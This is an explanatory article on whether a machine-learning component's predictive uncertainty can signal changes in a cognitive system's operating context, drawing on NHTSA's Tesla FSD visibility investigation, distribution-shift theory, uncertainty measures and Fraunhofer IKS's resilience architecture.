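# Can machine-learning components signal that a system's operating context has changed?

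## Context change, resilience and predictive uncertainty

Driverless cars, robots and medical instruments increasingly rely on components trained on examples instead of programmed by hand. These components work best on data that resemble their training data, but conditions change, as when the weather turns or a hospital buys a new scanner. A system that detects the change early can slow down, rely more on another sensor or hand control to a person. One possible signal of change is the component's own uncertainty, a number that engineers can often calculate from its output with little extra processing. Researchers disagree about whether uncertainty can serve this purpose, and some would rather run statistical tests on long streams of inputs or monitor the surroundings with separate sensors.

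Tesla's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (Supervised) or FSD, perceives the road only through cameras. As part of its move away from radar, which began in mid-2021, Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras cannot see well and warn the driver. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into whether this software works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the first stage, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes that the agency reviewed, FSD missed common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare or something in the air, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA is still investigating these concerns and has not determined that the software is defective. Tesla estimates that a later update might have affected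 three of the nine incidents. The second stage covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla, among many other questions, how much time passes between an obscurity coming into view and the system recognising it, and how the system does so. It gave "confidence scores" and "sensor status monitoring" as examples. A confidence score comes from the learned component, while sensor monitoring checks the camera from the outside, so the two examples reflect the two sides of the dispute.

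NHTSA's documents cover visibility but not Tesla's training data, so the case does not show that glare was missing from what FSD learned. Laboratory tests can isolate the effect of conditions missing from training. For *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) collected 4,006 street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. They had a network trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street images in clear daylight, label every pixel in the new images as road, car, person and so on. For each class, they divided the number of pixels correctly given that label by the number that had the label in either the prediction or the truth. The average across classes, expressed as a percentage, was 38.0. The network did tolerably well on road (71.9) and cars (71.2), worse on people (43.1) and very badly on riders (22.1).

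That network is old, but a stronger one did not close the gap. *IDD-AW* (2023) tested a then state-of-the-art model, also trained on Cityscapes, on driving scenes in bad weather, and it scored below 45. Those scenes also contain unstructured traffic that Cityscapes lacks, so weather alone does not explain the result. Neither figure measures whether the network's own output gave any warning, which is the question in dispute.

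### The system, its context and its faults

A *cognitive system* is a software-intensive system, such as a driverless car or a robot, that uses learned components to perceive, decide or act. Its *operating context* is everything outside the system that affects whether it works safely and well, including the surroundings, users, rules and other systems. A *context change* is a change in the operating context large enough that the system, as currently configured, may no longer meet its goals.

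A system's *operational design domain* (ODD) is the manufacturer's statement of the conditions under which the system is designed to work, such as "motorways, daylight, no snow". The context can change in ways that matter while the system remains within its ODD. For example, low sun can blind a camera even though it counts as "daylight". A car can also leave its ODD by straying a few metres past its approved area, and may still drive exactly as well as before.

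Engineers have an older vocabulary for problems inside a system. *Formalization and quantitative metrics for functional stability of edge computing systems* (2026) summarises the standard taxonomy: a fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is a departure from the specified behaviour. For example, a loose connector (fault) corrupts a camera frame in memory (error), and the car brakes unnecessarily (failure). Fault tolerance is meant to stop this chain before it reaches failure, for instance by having several duplicate units vote.

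When the sun shines into the car's camera, the camera, cable and neural network all work as built, but the network still misreads the road. The boundary between a fault and a change of context is a bit blurry. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) follows Jean-Claude Laprie in defining a fault as the presumed cause of a change in the system's state that may lead to failure, which, read literally, includes the sun. A useful test is whether the cause lies inside or outside the system, because the remedy depends on it. A second camera of the same type makes up for a dead one but doesn't help against glare, because the sun shines into both.

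Mario Trapp's essay *Understanding resilience* (2022), published by Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute for cognitive systems, makes the same distinction. Trapp adds that systems will often detect a context change internally, even though its cause is external, and gives the example of a machine-learning component that detects a high level of uncertainty. This is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it.

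### Resilience

Laprie defined resilience in 2008 as "the persistence of dependability when facing changes", and both Fraunhofer IKS and *Next Generation Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) start from this definition. Dependability comprises availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. Trapp reads Laprie's "changes" as including ones that nobody foresaw or could have foreseen. Separate detectors for fog and snow let a car recognise those two conditions, but no list of such detectors will ever be complete. Uncertainty is appealing as a signal largely because it could indicate a change in context without a specific detector for that change.

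Trapp defines resilience as "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts", which treats safety as a constraint and utility as the quantity to maximise. A car that pulls over whenever a cloud passes is safe but not very useful. False alarms reduce utility and missed changes threaten safety, so a signal of context change has to limit both.

A robust system keeps working under stress in its existing configuration, whereas a resilient system changes its configuration when the old one would no longer reach its goals. Trapp gives the example of an ant colony that someone moves to a new habitat. The colony survives by changing its behaviour, and sticking more firmly to its old routines would not help. In a cognitive system, the *adaptation manager* monitors the functional part and its context, and reconfigures the functional part when needed. It can only react to changes that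 reach it as some kind of signal.

Safety scientists also apply the term "resilience" to people and organisations. Erik Hollnagel, David Woods and Nancy Leveson tie it to the abilities to respond, monitor, anticipate and learn, and Woods has since built a theory of resilience on this tradition. Below, however, resilience means the ability to keep a system safe and useful by adapting it when its operating context changes.

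### Three ways for data to shift

A learned component meets its context only as data, so it helps to restate context change in those terms. Let $x$ be an input, such as a camera image, and $y$ the correct answer for it. Write $P(x,y)$ for the probability distribution of the training data and $Q(x,y)$ for that of the data met in operation. A *distribution shift* is any difference between $P$ and $Q$. Each distribution splits into two factors,

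$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

where $P(x)$ describes which inputs turn up and how often, and $P(y \mid x)$ describes which answer is right for a given input. The same split applies to $Q$.

In a *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct label for a given input does not: $Q(x) \neq P(x)$, while $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$. The usual driving example is fog, in which a pedestrian looks different but is still a pedestrian. In medicine, the same tumour may appear with a different contrast after a hospital replaces its scanner. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) call such shifts label-preserving in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*.

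A *semantic shift* brings new classes. $Q$ gives some probability to answers $y$ that never occur under $P$, so the component has no correct output for those cases. In an example from Li and colleagues, a network that has learned only cars and trucks must classify a dog as one or the other. Similarly, a chest X-ray classifier with only the labels "healthy" and "pneumonia" has no correct label for a patient with tuberculosis.

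In a *concept shift*, the relation between input and answer changes, so $Q(y \mid x) \neq P(y \mid x)$. Suppose a car learns to drive where the law allows a right turn at a red light and then enters a city that forbids it. The camera image of the junction may be identical, but the right action is now to wait. Or suppose a medical association lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130. A patient who measures 135 now has hypertension, although the same reading did not meet the earlier threshold.

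Real changes usually combine these shifts. A car shipped to another continent encounters new light, new vehicles and new rules all at once. A *harmful shift* is one that lowers the component's performance, as bad weather did for the Cityscapes network. If green cars became fashionable, $P(x)$ would also change, but a competent network would probably perform just as well.

A shift also differs from an unusual input. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input is a single input drawn from a distribution other than the training distribution. Suppose 10% of a network's training images were night scenes, and the car using it now drives 60% of its hours at night. The shift is large, but no single night image is unusual, because the network was trained on thousands like it. All these inputs are OOD under the definition, but the shift can be detected only from the proportions of day and night images.

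### Predictive uncertainty

*Predictive uncertainty* is a number computed from a model's output that measures how unsure the model is of its answer. For a classifier the computation starts from one raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

People read $p_k$ as the probability of class $k$, but training does not guarantee that it matches how often the model is right. The sum includes only the classes the model was trained on, so no probability is reserved for inputs that belong to none of them.

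The simplest measure is the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), $\max_k p_k$. A low value means high uncertainty. *Entropy* uses the whole output instead of its largest entry:

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero when one class has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$ for $K$ classes, when all classes are equally likely. Entropy usually falls as MSP rises, but the two measures can disagree. The outputs (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both have an MSP of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.673 and 0.950 nats, because the second output spreads the remaining probability over two classes instead of one. MSP is a crude way to detect OOD inputs, but Li and colleagues note that it tends to match the best methods even on the more sophisticated benchmarks.

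A model's predictions can be uncertain for two reasons. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data would not remove it. The fog and snow images of Sakaridis and colleagues illustrate this. Annotators first labelled each image by itself, leaving blank whatever they could not identify. They then used the original video and a photograph of the same place in clear weather to fill in or correct what they could. The regions that changed between the two rounds are those where the single image did not contain enough information for even a careful person to determine the label. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited knowledge of the right model, and more data of the relevant kind would reduce it. For example, a network trained on only three snow scenes has epistemic uncertainty about a fourth.

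To separate the two, practitioners train several plausible models, for example the same network from different random starting points, and compare their outputs. Let $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ be the outputs of $M$ models for one input and $\bar p$ their average. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\Big[H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)\Big]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

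The aleatoric part is the average uncertainty of the individual models. The epistemic part is the extra uncertainty introduced by averaging their predictions, and it grows as the models disagree more. It is never negative, because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

Two models each assign probabilities to the classes "pedestrian" and "shadow". If one outputs (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the total uncertainty is the entropy of that average, $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats. Each model alone has an entropy of $-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln 0.1 = 0.325$, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the remaining 0.368 is epistemic. If both models instead output (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total are the same, but each model alone has an entropy of 0.693, so the epistemic part is zero.

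| Model A | Model B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

The total alone does not show whether the two models contradict each other or are both uncertain. As the bottom row shows, two models that agree have no epistemic uncertainty by this measure, though both may still be wrong. The formula measures disagreement among the particular models trained, which is only a proxy for ignorance. With a single network, $M = 1$ and the epistemic part is zero by construction.

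### Grading a detector

An engineer can turn an uncertainty score into an alarm by picking a threshold and treating every input that scores above it as changed. A lower threshold catches more changes but raises more false alarms. Researchers therefore often evaluate the score separately from the threshold, usually with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of changed inputs caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area is the chance that the detector scores a random changed input above a random normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

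Suppose four normal images get scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four foggy ones get 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Pairing each foggy image with each normal one gives 16 pairs. The foggy image has the higher score in 14 of them, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

*FPR@95* is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. Lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate", which confuses people because "positive" here means "normal", so a false positive is a missed change rather than a false alarm. Four normal images are too few to accept exactly 95% of them, but a threshold just above 0.6 accepts all four. At that threshold, which somebody might want to use, the detector misses two of the four foggy images despite its respectable AUROC of 0.875.

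Neither number depends on how rare changed inputs are on the road. To calculate either one, someone must first sort the test inputs into "normal" and "changed", so what the numbers mean depends on what that person counted as changed.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

Asking whether the context has changed is different from asking whether an input is unlike the training data or whether a prediction is wrong. The first question is about the world outside the system, usually over some stretch of time, and whether the present configuration still suits it. The second is about how typical a single input $x$ is under $P(x)$. The third depends on the correct answer $y$, and a prediction can be wrong even when the context has not changed and the input resembles the training data.

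A wrong prediction, an unfamiliar input and a changed context can each occur without the other two. On a clear day, on a familiar street, a network may mistake a half-hidden cyclist for part of a hedge, even though the context has not changed and the image is typical of the training set. If a new law forbids turning on red at a junction, the context has changed and a car that still turns on red is making the wrong decision, but the image is familiar. A lorry with a strange mural on its side may be unlike anything in the training data, yet the network may still label it a lorry, and the context has not changed in a way that calls for a new configuration. When a car starts to drive mostly at night, the context may well have changed enough to matter, even though almost every input looks familiar and most predictions are right.

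MSP and entropy are functions of $p(y \mid x)$, the model's distribution over answers for one input. They relate most directly to whether the prediction is wrong. Using them to detect unfamiliar inputs or changed contexts requires the further assumption that such inputs or contexts make the model's answers less certain.

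## How a resilience architecture uses a signal of context change

Trapp's design for resilient systems relies on this assumption at only one point. Fraunhofer IKS published the design as four essays between September 2022 and January 2023. The essays deal mostly with software architecture and mention the uncertainty of a learned component only twice, each time as an example.

### Why adaptation needs its own layer

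Trapp begins by claiming that engineers cannot predict a system's context well enough to build one fixed solution for it. This holds for a driverless car in a city and also in more controlled settings. Fraunhofer IKS gives the example of a factory robot that always works in the same way beside a person, whose receptiveness may vary with the time of day or with motivation.

A long list of rules would be only a partial remedy, because a street presents endless situations. In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 2* (2022), Trapp gives the example of a sensible rule that a car should slow down near parked lorries because it might overlook people there. Trapp uses Cynefin, David Snowden's decision-making framework, to work out how far such rules can go. A problem is "clear" if engineers know everything about it and can write the rules directly. It is "complicated" if they know the key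 relationships but need a model to work out the right adaptation for each case. They can still do that work during development, which Trapp calls planned adaptation, and can verify every configuration before anyone uses the system.

Open traffic is "complex" because it has too many cases, in too much detail, to analyse in advance. Trapp proposes moving the analysis into the running system, which then has to find only one good configuration for its current situation. The system can also use measured values where engineers would have had to assume the worst. The last category, "chaotic", covers situations for which the system lacks the necessary concepts. Trapp sees no option there except to react safely, with an emergency stop if necessary, and report the situation to the engineers.

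Many systems already adapt to their context, but in ways that are hard to see. Programmers write the adaptation into ordinary code as flags and nested if-then statements. Adaptation can be even harder to see in a neural network. If a network has learned to drive more slowly in fog, nobody can point to the part responsible. Trapp argued in his first essay for Fraunhofer IKS that nobody can control adaptation of this kind. The number of possible combinations supports his argument, since ten components with five settings each have $5^{10}$, or almost ten million. If the settings depend on flags scattered through the code, engineers cannot list, let alone test, the combinations that can occur.

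Trapp concludes that adaptation needs its own explicit layer. He cites twenty years of research on self-adaptive systems but doesn't compare an explicit layer with an implicit one in any real product. The point about listing configurations is convincing without that comparison, but it shows only that an explicit layer is easier to check, not that it adapts better. He also advises against using machine learning for the layer itself because it is already hard to assure the safety of learned components.

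### The adaptation loop

In Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 3* (2022), Trapp divides the system into a managed system and a managing system. The managed system does the work. In a car, it would include the sensors, the networks that interpret their data, the planner and the controls. The managing system is the adaptation manager, which does not drive the car.

The manager runs the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge), which Trapp takes from Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess's *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). It monitors the state of the managed system and the context outside it, analyses whether another configuration would better meet the system's goals and, if so, plans and executes the change. It then keeps monitoring so it can correct an adaptation that turned out badly. The loop does not fix how much the internal state and the external context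 should each contribute to monitoring.

All these steps draw on shared knowledge about the system's goals, state and context. Trapp wants engineers to supply this knowledge as *models at runtime*, which are the same kinds of models they use during development, but stored in the running system and linked to it so that a change in either is carried over to the other. If the radar fails, its entry in the model changes to "unavailable". If the manager replaces the radar with another sensor in the model, the software makes the same replacement in the car. Trapp's models of the context use general concepts such as "solid body", so they do not need a learned class for every object.

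For safety-relevant systems, Trapp usually restricts the manager to *mode management*, although it could in principle alter the system in any way. Each component has a few modes, such as alternative algorithms for a path planner, and each mode has parameters, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance. Engineers define which modes are permissible under which constraints, and the manager searches the permissible combinations for the one with the highest utility. Engineers therefore don't write rules for when to choose a mode, as they would with the if-then statements that Trapp wants to replace. Mode management also lets them check in advance that no permissible combination is inconsistent or causes a deadlock.

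Because of this restriction, the system can respond to an unforeseen context only with a configuration that somebody has already prepared, even if high uncertainty reveals the change.

Trapp adds an outer loop for cases where the manager finds no good configuration. The manager records the situation and the reasons for the failure, and engineers revise the goals and the manager itself. He expects this report to be much more useful to them than hours of raw camera video. Engineers can also run a new subsystem in "shadow mode", where it processes live data without influencing the vehicle, to find problems before release.

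### Keeping the adaptation safe

So far the manager maximises utility. The fourth essay, Fraunhofer IKS's *The Story of Resilience, Part 4* (2023), adds *adaptive safety control*, which has to keep the remaining risk of the managed system below the acceptable risk at all times. The whole design then fits in one line. Let $C$ be the set of prepared configurations and $\hat z$ the manager's estimate of the current context. Let $S(\hat z) \subseteq C$ be the configurations that are safe in that context and $U(c, \hat z)$ the utility of configuration $c$ there. The manager chooses

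$$c^{*} = \arg\max_{c \,\in\, S(\hat z)} U(c, \hat z).$$

The safe set and the utility both depend on the estimate $\hat z$. If the context changes but $\hat z$ does not, the manager keeps choosing the best safe configuration for the old context.

Taking this risk makes worst-case assumptions unnecessary. Trapp's group proposed the same idea earlier under the name *dynamic safety management*. According to the abstract in Fraunhofer IKS's *Neues Paper*, strict worst-case assumptions make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost, so a system should instead consider the risk of its actual situation.

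Trapp's slides for a talk in September 2025 contain an example. Carmakers rate a hazard by how often the situation occurs (exposure, up to E4), how hard it is for people to avert harm (controllability, up to C3) and how bad the harm would be (severity, up to S3). From the three ratings they derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which runs from A to D and determines how rigorously they must guard against the failure. Trapp (2025), in *Resilience Revisited*, rates a cruise control that accelerates without being asked to:

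| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | C |
| Motorway | E4 | C1 | S3 | B |

At design time the worse rating applies, so the carmaker must build the function to level C everywhere. A car that can establish at runtime that it is on a motorway could use a configuration that meets only level B. This works only if the car really is on a motorway, so in the slides the position and map data that establish the situation have their own integrity level. By the same logic, any signal that allows a system to relax its precautions, or keep them relaxed, would also need an integrity level.

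Trapp distinguishes three levels of awareness to address how much of this reasoning the system should do for itself. The levels are pictured as an iceberg, with the visible change of configuration above the water and the analysis behind it below.

At the architecture level, people do the risk analysis and write the safety concept during development. The running system needs only information about which components it can use, in which configuration and under which conditions. Engineers can record this in a *contract* for each configuration of each component. The contract lists the assumptions that must hold for the component to use that configuration, and guarantees that describe the quality of its output if those assumptions hold. An assumption may concern the component's inputs or the environment, such as a dry road or a maximum speed. Schneider and Trapp (2011) had already worked out how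 to turn a related device, the conditional safety certificate, into a model that a system can evaluate while it runs.

Trapp illustrates how a contract works with a yaw-rate sensor, which measures how fast a car is turning about its vertical axis. When the car drives into a cold, foggy valley, the temperature drops and the sensor loses its calibration. The manager replaces it with an estimator, software that calculates the yaw rate from other data. The estimate has lower quality, so components that use it must switch to other algorithms or parameters, which changes their outputs. The adaptation spreads through the system until every component's assumptions match the guarantees of the components that feed it.

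At the level of safety requirements, the system also changes what it must achieve. Trapp describes a small driverless shuttle in a crowded pedestrian area. Above 5 km/h, it follows a safety concept that makes it stop as soon as anyone comes too close. Under that concept it would never move off again in a dense crowd, so at standstill it follows another, in which it monitors whether people are paying attention and creeps into gaps as they make way, as a human driver would. The two concepts need different sensors and limits, so the system must first choose the requirements and then look for an architecture that satisfies them.

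The third level would be awareness of risk. A car can calculate the probability of a collision and multiply it by the severity. Many authors call the result a risk assessment, but Trapp calls it a metric, because engineers made the judgement that a car which follows the calculation is safe enough, and the car only follows the rules they derived from it. He knows of no system that decides for itself what risk is acceptable. He thinks this is good, partly for ethical reasons and partly because the more of the reasoning engineers hand over, the less likely they are to be able to assure the result.

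*State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) finds that designers have largely ignored estimated risk in the decisions of self-adaptive systems, and recommends that systems weigh risk at runtime alongside cost and benefit. This does not conflict with the position above, because a system can estimate a risk without setting the limit. Whether or not the system sets the limit, its estimate will be wrong if its picture of the context is wrong.

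### One uncertain camera, traced through the loop

In the fourth essay's other example of a configuration change, a learned vision component detects high uncertainty or an out-of-distribution problem. Trapp writes that the system must then use different sensors, change how it fuses their data or adapt the planner. He does not work through the example, but it can be illustrated with invented numbers.

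Suppose a car has a camera with a learned pedestrian detector, and a radar. The contract for the "camera" configuration guarantees that the car detects pedestrians at 60 metres, on the assumption that the detector's average uncertainty over the last second is below some threshold. The contract for the "radar" configuration guarantees only 20 metres but makes no assumption about the camera. The planner must always be able to stop within the guaranteed distance $d$. With a speed $v$, a reaction time of $t = 0.5$ s and braking at $a = 4$ m/s², this means

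$$v t + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d.$$

With $d = 60$ m, the car may drive at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h). It then enters fog, where the detector actually finds pedestrians only within 20 m.

If the detector works as intended, its uncertainty rises above the threshold and the manager detects this in its monitoring step. The camera contract's assumption no longer holds, so the analysis step rules out the camera configuration. The manager plans a switch to radar, puts $d = 20$ m into the inequality and gets a new speed limit of 10.8 m/s, or about 39 km/h. It then executes the plan by slowing the car and changing the sensor.

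If the uncertainty stays low, the camera's contract appears to hold and the car continues at 72 km/h. When the detector finds a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake and hits the person at about 64 km/h. Every part of the manager has worked as its engineers intended. The design depends on the signal only for the assumption in the camera's contract, but an error there makes the guarantee false with no visible sign of a fault.

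Monitoring therefore requires uncertainty to rise when the context changes in a way that matters. With an object detector, missed objects pose a further problem. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that such a detector typically outputs a box around each detected object, with a class label and a confidence score. A pedestrian it misses entirely gets no box and so no score. If the detector finds only the nearest objects in fog, and finds them easily, its average confidence may even stay high. A network that labels every pixel avoids this problem because it outputs probabilities for the whole image.

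The analysis step has to distinguish a changed context from a brief difficulty. A half-hidden cyclist on a clear day can raise uncertainty for a few frames, and a manager that changed sensors each time would make the car useless. Averaging uncertainty over a second or more helps but delays the response. The threshold should also match the point at which the 60-metre guarantee fails. The car does not need to adapt if uncertainty rises but the detection distance is unaffected. The accident just described happens when the detection distance shrinks and uncertainty does not rise. The same paper on runtime monitoring proposes measures that suit this step because they count dangerous and safe situations instead of familiar and unfamiliar images. Safety gain is the proportion of dangerous images that a monitor correctly filters out, residual hazard is the proportion of dangerous images it lets through,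 and availability cost is the proportion of safe images it wrongly rejects.

The analysis can also combine uncertainty with other information. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, feed the uncertainties of a detector's data and model into a Bayesian network, a graph of linked probabilities, together with environmental conditions that a risk analysis has identified as critical. In a case study on automated valet parking, the network calculates expected performance and its variance from the current conditions. A system that can observe fog directly can therefore lower its estimate of safety even while the detector remains confident, provided that engineers have listed fog as a critical condition. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*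 (2025) adapts RAIM, a satellite navigation check that tests whether redundant measurements agree, to decide whether an aircraft should treat a position calculated from camera images as available.

Planning requires more than a yes-or-no signal. Radar is a good replacement for a camera in fog, a clean second camera helps if dirt covers the first, and no change of sensor helps if the traffic rules are new. A single uncertainty value can be the same in all these cases, so a manager that receives only that value cannot select the remedy that fits. It will tend to choose a response that helps in most of them, such as slowing down. The finer adjustments that make Trapp's design attractive require information about roughly what has changed and how far performance has fallen. Whatever the manager switches to must also be free of the same problem, and the camera's uncertainty does not indicate whether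 the radar is.

Execution takes time, because the manager must reconfigure components in the right order while the car is moving and keep the system consistent as it does so. At 72 km/h the car travels 20 metres in each second of delay. The signal has to arrive early enough for the whole chain of steps to finish, which makes NHTSA's question to Tesla about recognition time relevant. When the fog clears, the uncertainty has to fall again, and the manager can detect this only if the camera and detector keep running in the background after the car has stopped relying on them.

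The outer loop depends on the signal, so it corrects only the failures that the system detects. If a change never raises uncertainty, the system produces no report. Engineers would learn of the change from a crash, from a driver who intervened or from a second system in shadow mode that disagreed with the first.

The signal is much less of a concern in the yaw-rate example. Engineers know that cold disturbs the sensor, so a thermometer could trigger the change, and they can use a climate chamber to test how the error varies with temperature. For the camera, the trigger is the output of the same network whose failure it should reveal. This fits poorly with Trapp's advice to keep machine learning out of the adaptation layer. Engineers may verify every rule and configuration in that layer, but if uncertainty is the trigger, a learned component still determines when the layer acts.

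An independent safeguard provides only limited help. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) calculates the minimum distance that a car should keep from others, but it relies on perception to detect them first, so it does not protect a pedestrian whom every sensor has missed. Trapp wants systems to adapt RSS's braking parameters to dry, wet or snowy roads, but ice on a clear day lengthens the braking distance without necessarily making a vision network more uncertain.

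### What the group has published since

None of the four essays gives a figure for how often a component's uncertainty reveals a change of context. Fraunhofer IKS had tested uncertainty methods itself in 2020, but the essays do not cite that test.

Trapp's 2025 slides keep the same definition of resilience, which his chair at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) also uses, but the architecture is now more detailed. The slides place self-awareness and an assessment of the system's own capabilities alongside context awareness and risk assessment. A component's uncertainty would fit naturally under capability assessment because it describes how well the detector is working, and another source can identify the cause.

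The monitoring example in the same slides checks a learned person detector with a second system instead of using the detector's own uncertainty. The second system looks for body parts to check whether each reported person is a true detection. For traffic signs, the slides similarly pair a learned octagon detector with one that uses conventional computer vision. Unlike the network's own confidence, a separate check can reveal an error when the network is confidently wrong. However, the second system cannot find people the first detector missed unless it also searches the rest of the image.

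*Safety-Counter-Player* (Trapp, Herd and Frank, 2025) changes the consequences of a failed signal by splitting the system into a safety-player and a counter-player. The safety-player makes critical interventions, and only when absolutely necessary, while the counter-player optimises performance. According to the slides, the counter-player lies outside the safety-critical path, so it may use AI or cloud data that engineers could not otherwise justify. The safety-player sends the counter-player an alertness value between 0 and 1 instead of a simple stop signal, so the counter-player can change its behaviour before an intervention becomes necessary.

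The slides illustrate the gain with a braking distance that shrinks from 24.1 to 9.6 metres when the safety monitor assumes the hardest physically possible braking instead of comfortable braking. Those figures match a car at 50 km/h braking at 10 m/s² instead of 4 m/s². If an uncertainty signal informs only the counter-player, a missed change should reduce comfort or cause delay, and the safety-player remains as the final safeguard. This holds only if the safety-player can recognise the danger without that signal. The shorter braking distance also leaves less room to respond if the danger is detected late.

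*Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees* (Kreutz, Weiß and Trapp, 2025) deals with the set $S(\hat z)$ directly. Its method lets engineers assess safety at design time and lets the system work out at runtime which adaptations are safe, given what it observes of its context and its own state. Because these observations may be imprecise, the method combines several sources by fuzzy inference, which works with degrees of truth ("fairly wet") instead of yes or no. Kreutz et al. tested it in a case study with mobile robots. The method reduces the dependence on any one signal, but the quality of the combined observations still limits the quality of the safe set.

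*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) tests a fuzzy monitor that looks for perception errors in driving, and scores it partly by the safety it adds. For that test, the paper assumes that another monitor already detects when the car leaves its operational design domain, and it filters the data accordingly. The result can therefore show how well the fuzzy monitor works inside the domain, but not whether it would notice the car leaving.

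The institute is still interested in uncertainty. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems* advertises a service that quantifies uncertainty for clients and builds it into their safety and risk management. TUM's *Collaborations and top research areas from the last five years* lists an August 2025 paper that examines calibration in networks on small embedded computers. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a network outputs match how often it is right. The two listed papers dated 2026 are about fault trees and adversarial control. None of this work aims to measure how often a change of context raises a component's uncertainty, or how often the uncertainty stays low despite the change.

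## The case for uncertainty as the signal

A driverless car's vision network processes every camera frame, including the first one in fog. Its uncertainty about that frame is available as soon as its prediction is, without anyone having to supply the correct answer. A statistical test on a stream of frames needs time to collect them, and a car will have a fog sensor only if an engineer anticipated fog.

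The other advantage of uncertainty is that it concerns the task. If the network labels a lorry with a strange mural as a lorry with high confidence, the car does not need to change sensors, although a novelty detector would raise an alarm. The adaptation manager needs to detect when the component is performing poorly, and the component's uncertainty is the most direct estimate of that.

Fraunhofer IKS, the institute behind Trapp's design, has made this case in a white paper. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, argues that calibrated confidence combined with awareness of OOD inputs can reduce the number of unknown unsafe scenarios. How well this works depends on how engineers calculate the uncertainty.

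### The softmax baseline

The simplest method raises an alarm whenever the maximum softmax probability (MSP) falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes their method as still hard to beat.

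Hendrycks and Gimpel did not claim that anyone should take the probability at face value. When they fed random noise into a network trained on handwritten digits, its MSP averaged 91%. A detector, however, only needs noise to score lower than digits do. If most digits score 99%, then 91% is low. The AUROC for digits against noise was 0.90, and other pairs gave the following results:

| Training data | Changed inputs | Average MSP on changed inputs | AUROC |
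|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 10 classes | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed characters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Newspaper text | Tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Newspaper text | Weblogs | 93% | 0.61 |

In the last two rows the network labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The signal is much weaker for weblogs (AUROC 0.61) than for tweets, but weblogs are also closer to newspaper style. Whether 0.61 is a failure depends on how many more mistakes the network makes on weblogs than on newspaper text, which this AUROC does not measure. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested whether a low MSP picks out the normal inputs that a network gets wrong. The AUROC for this was 0.97 for digits and 0.93 for the small photographs, so the MSP tracks difficulty with the task, at least on familiar data.

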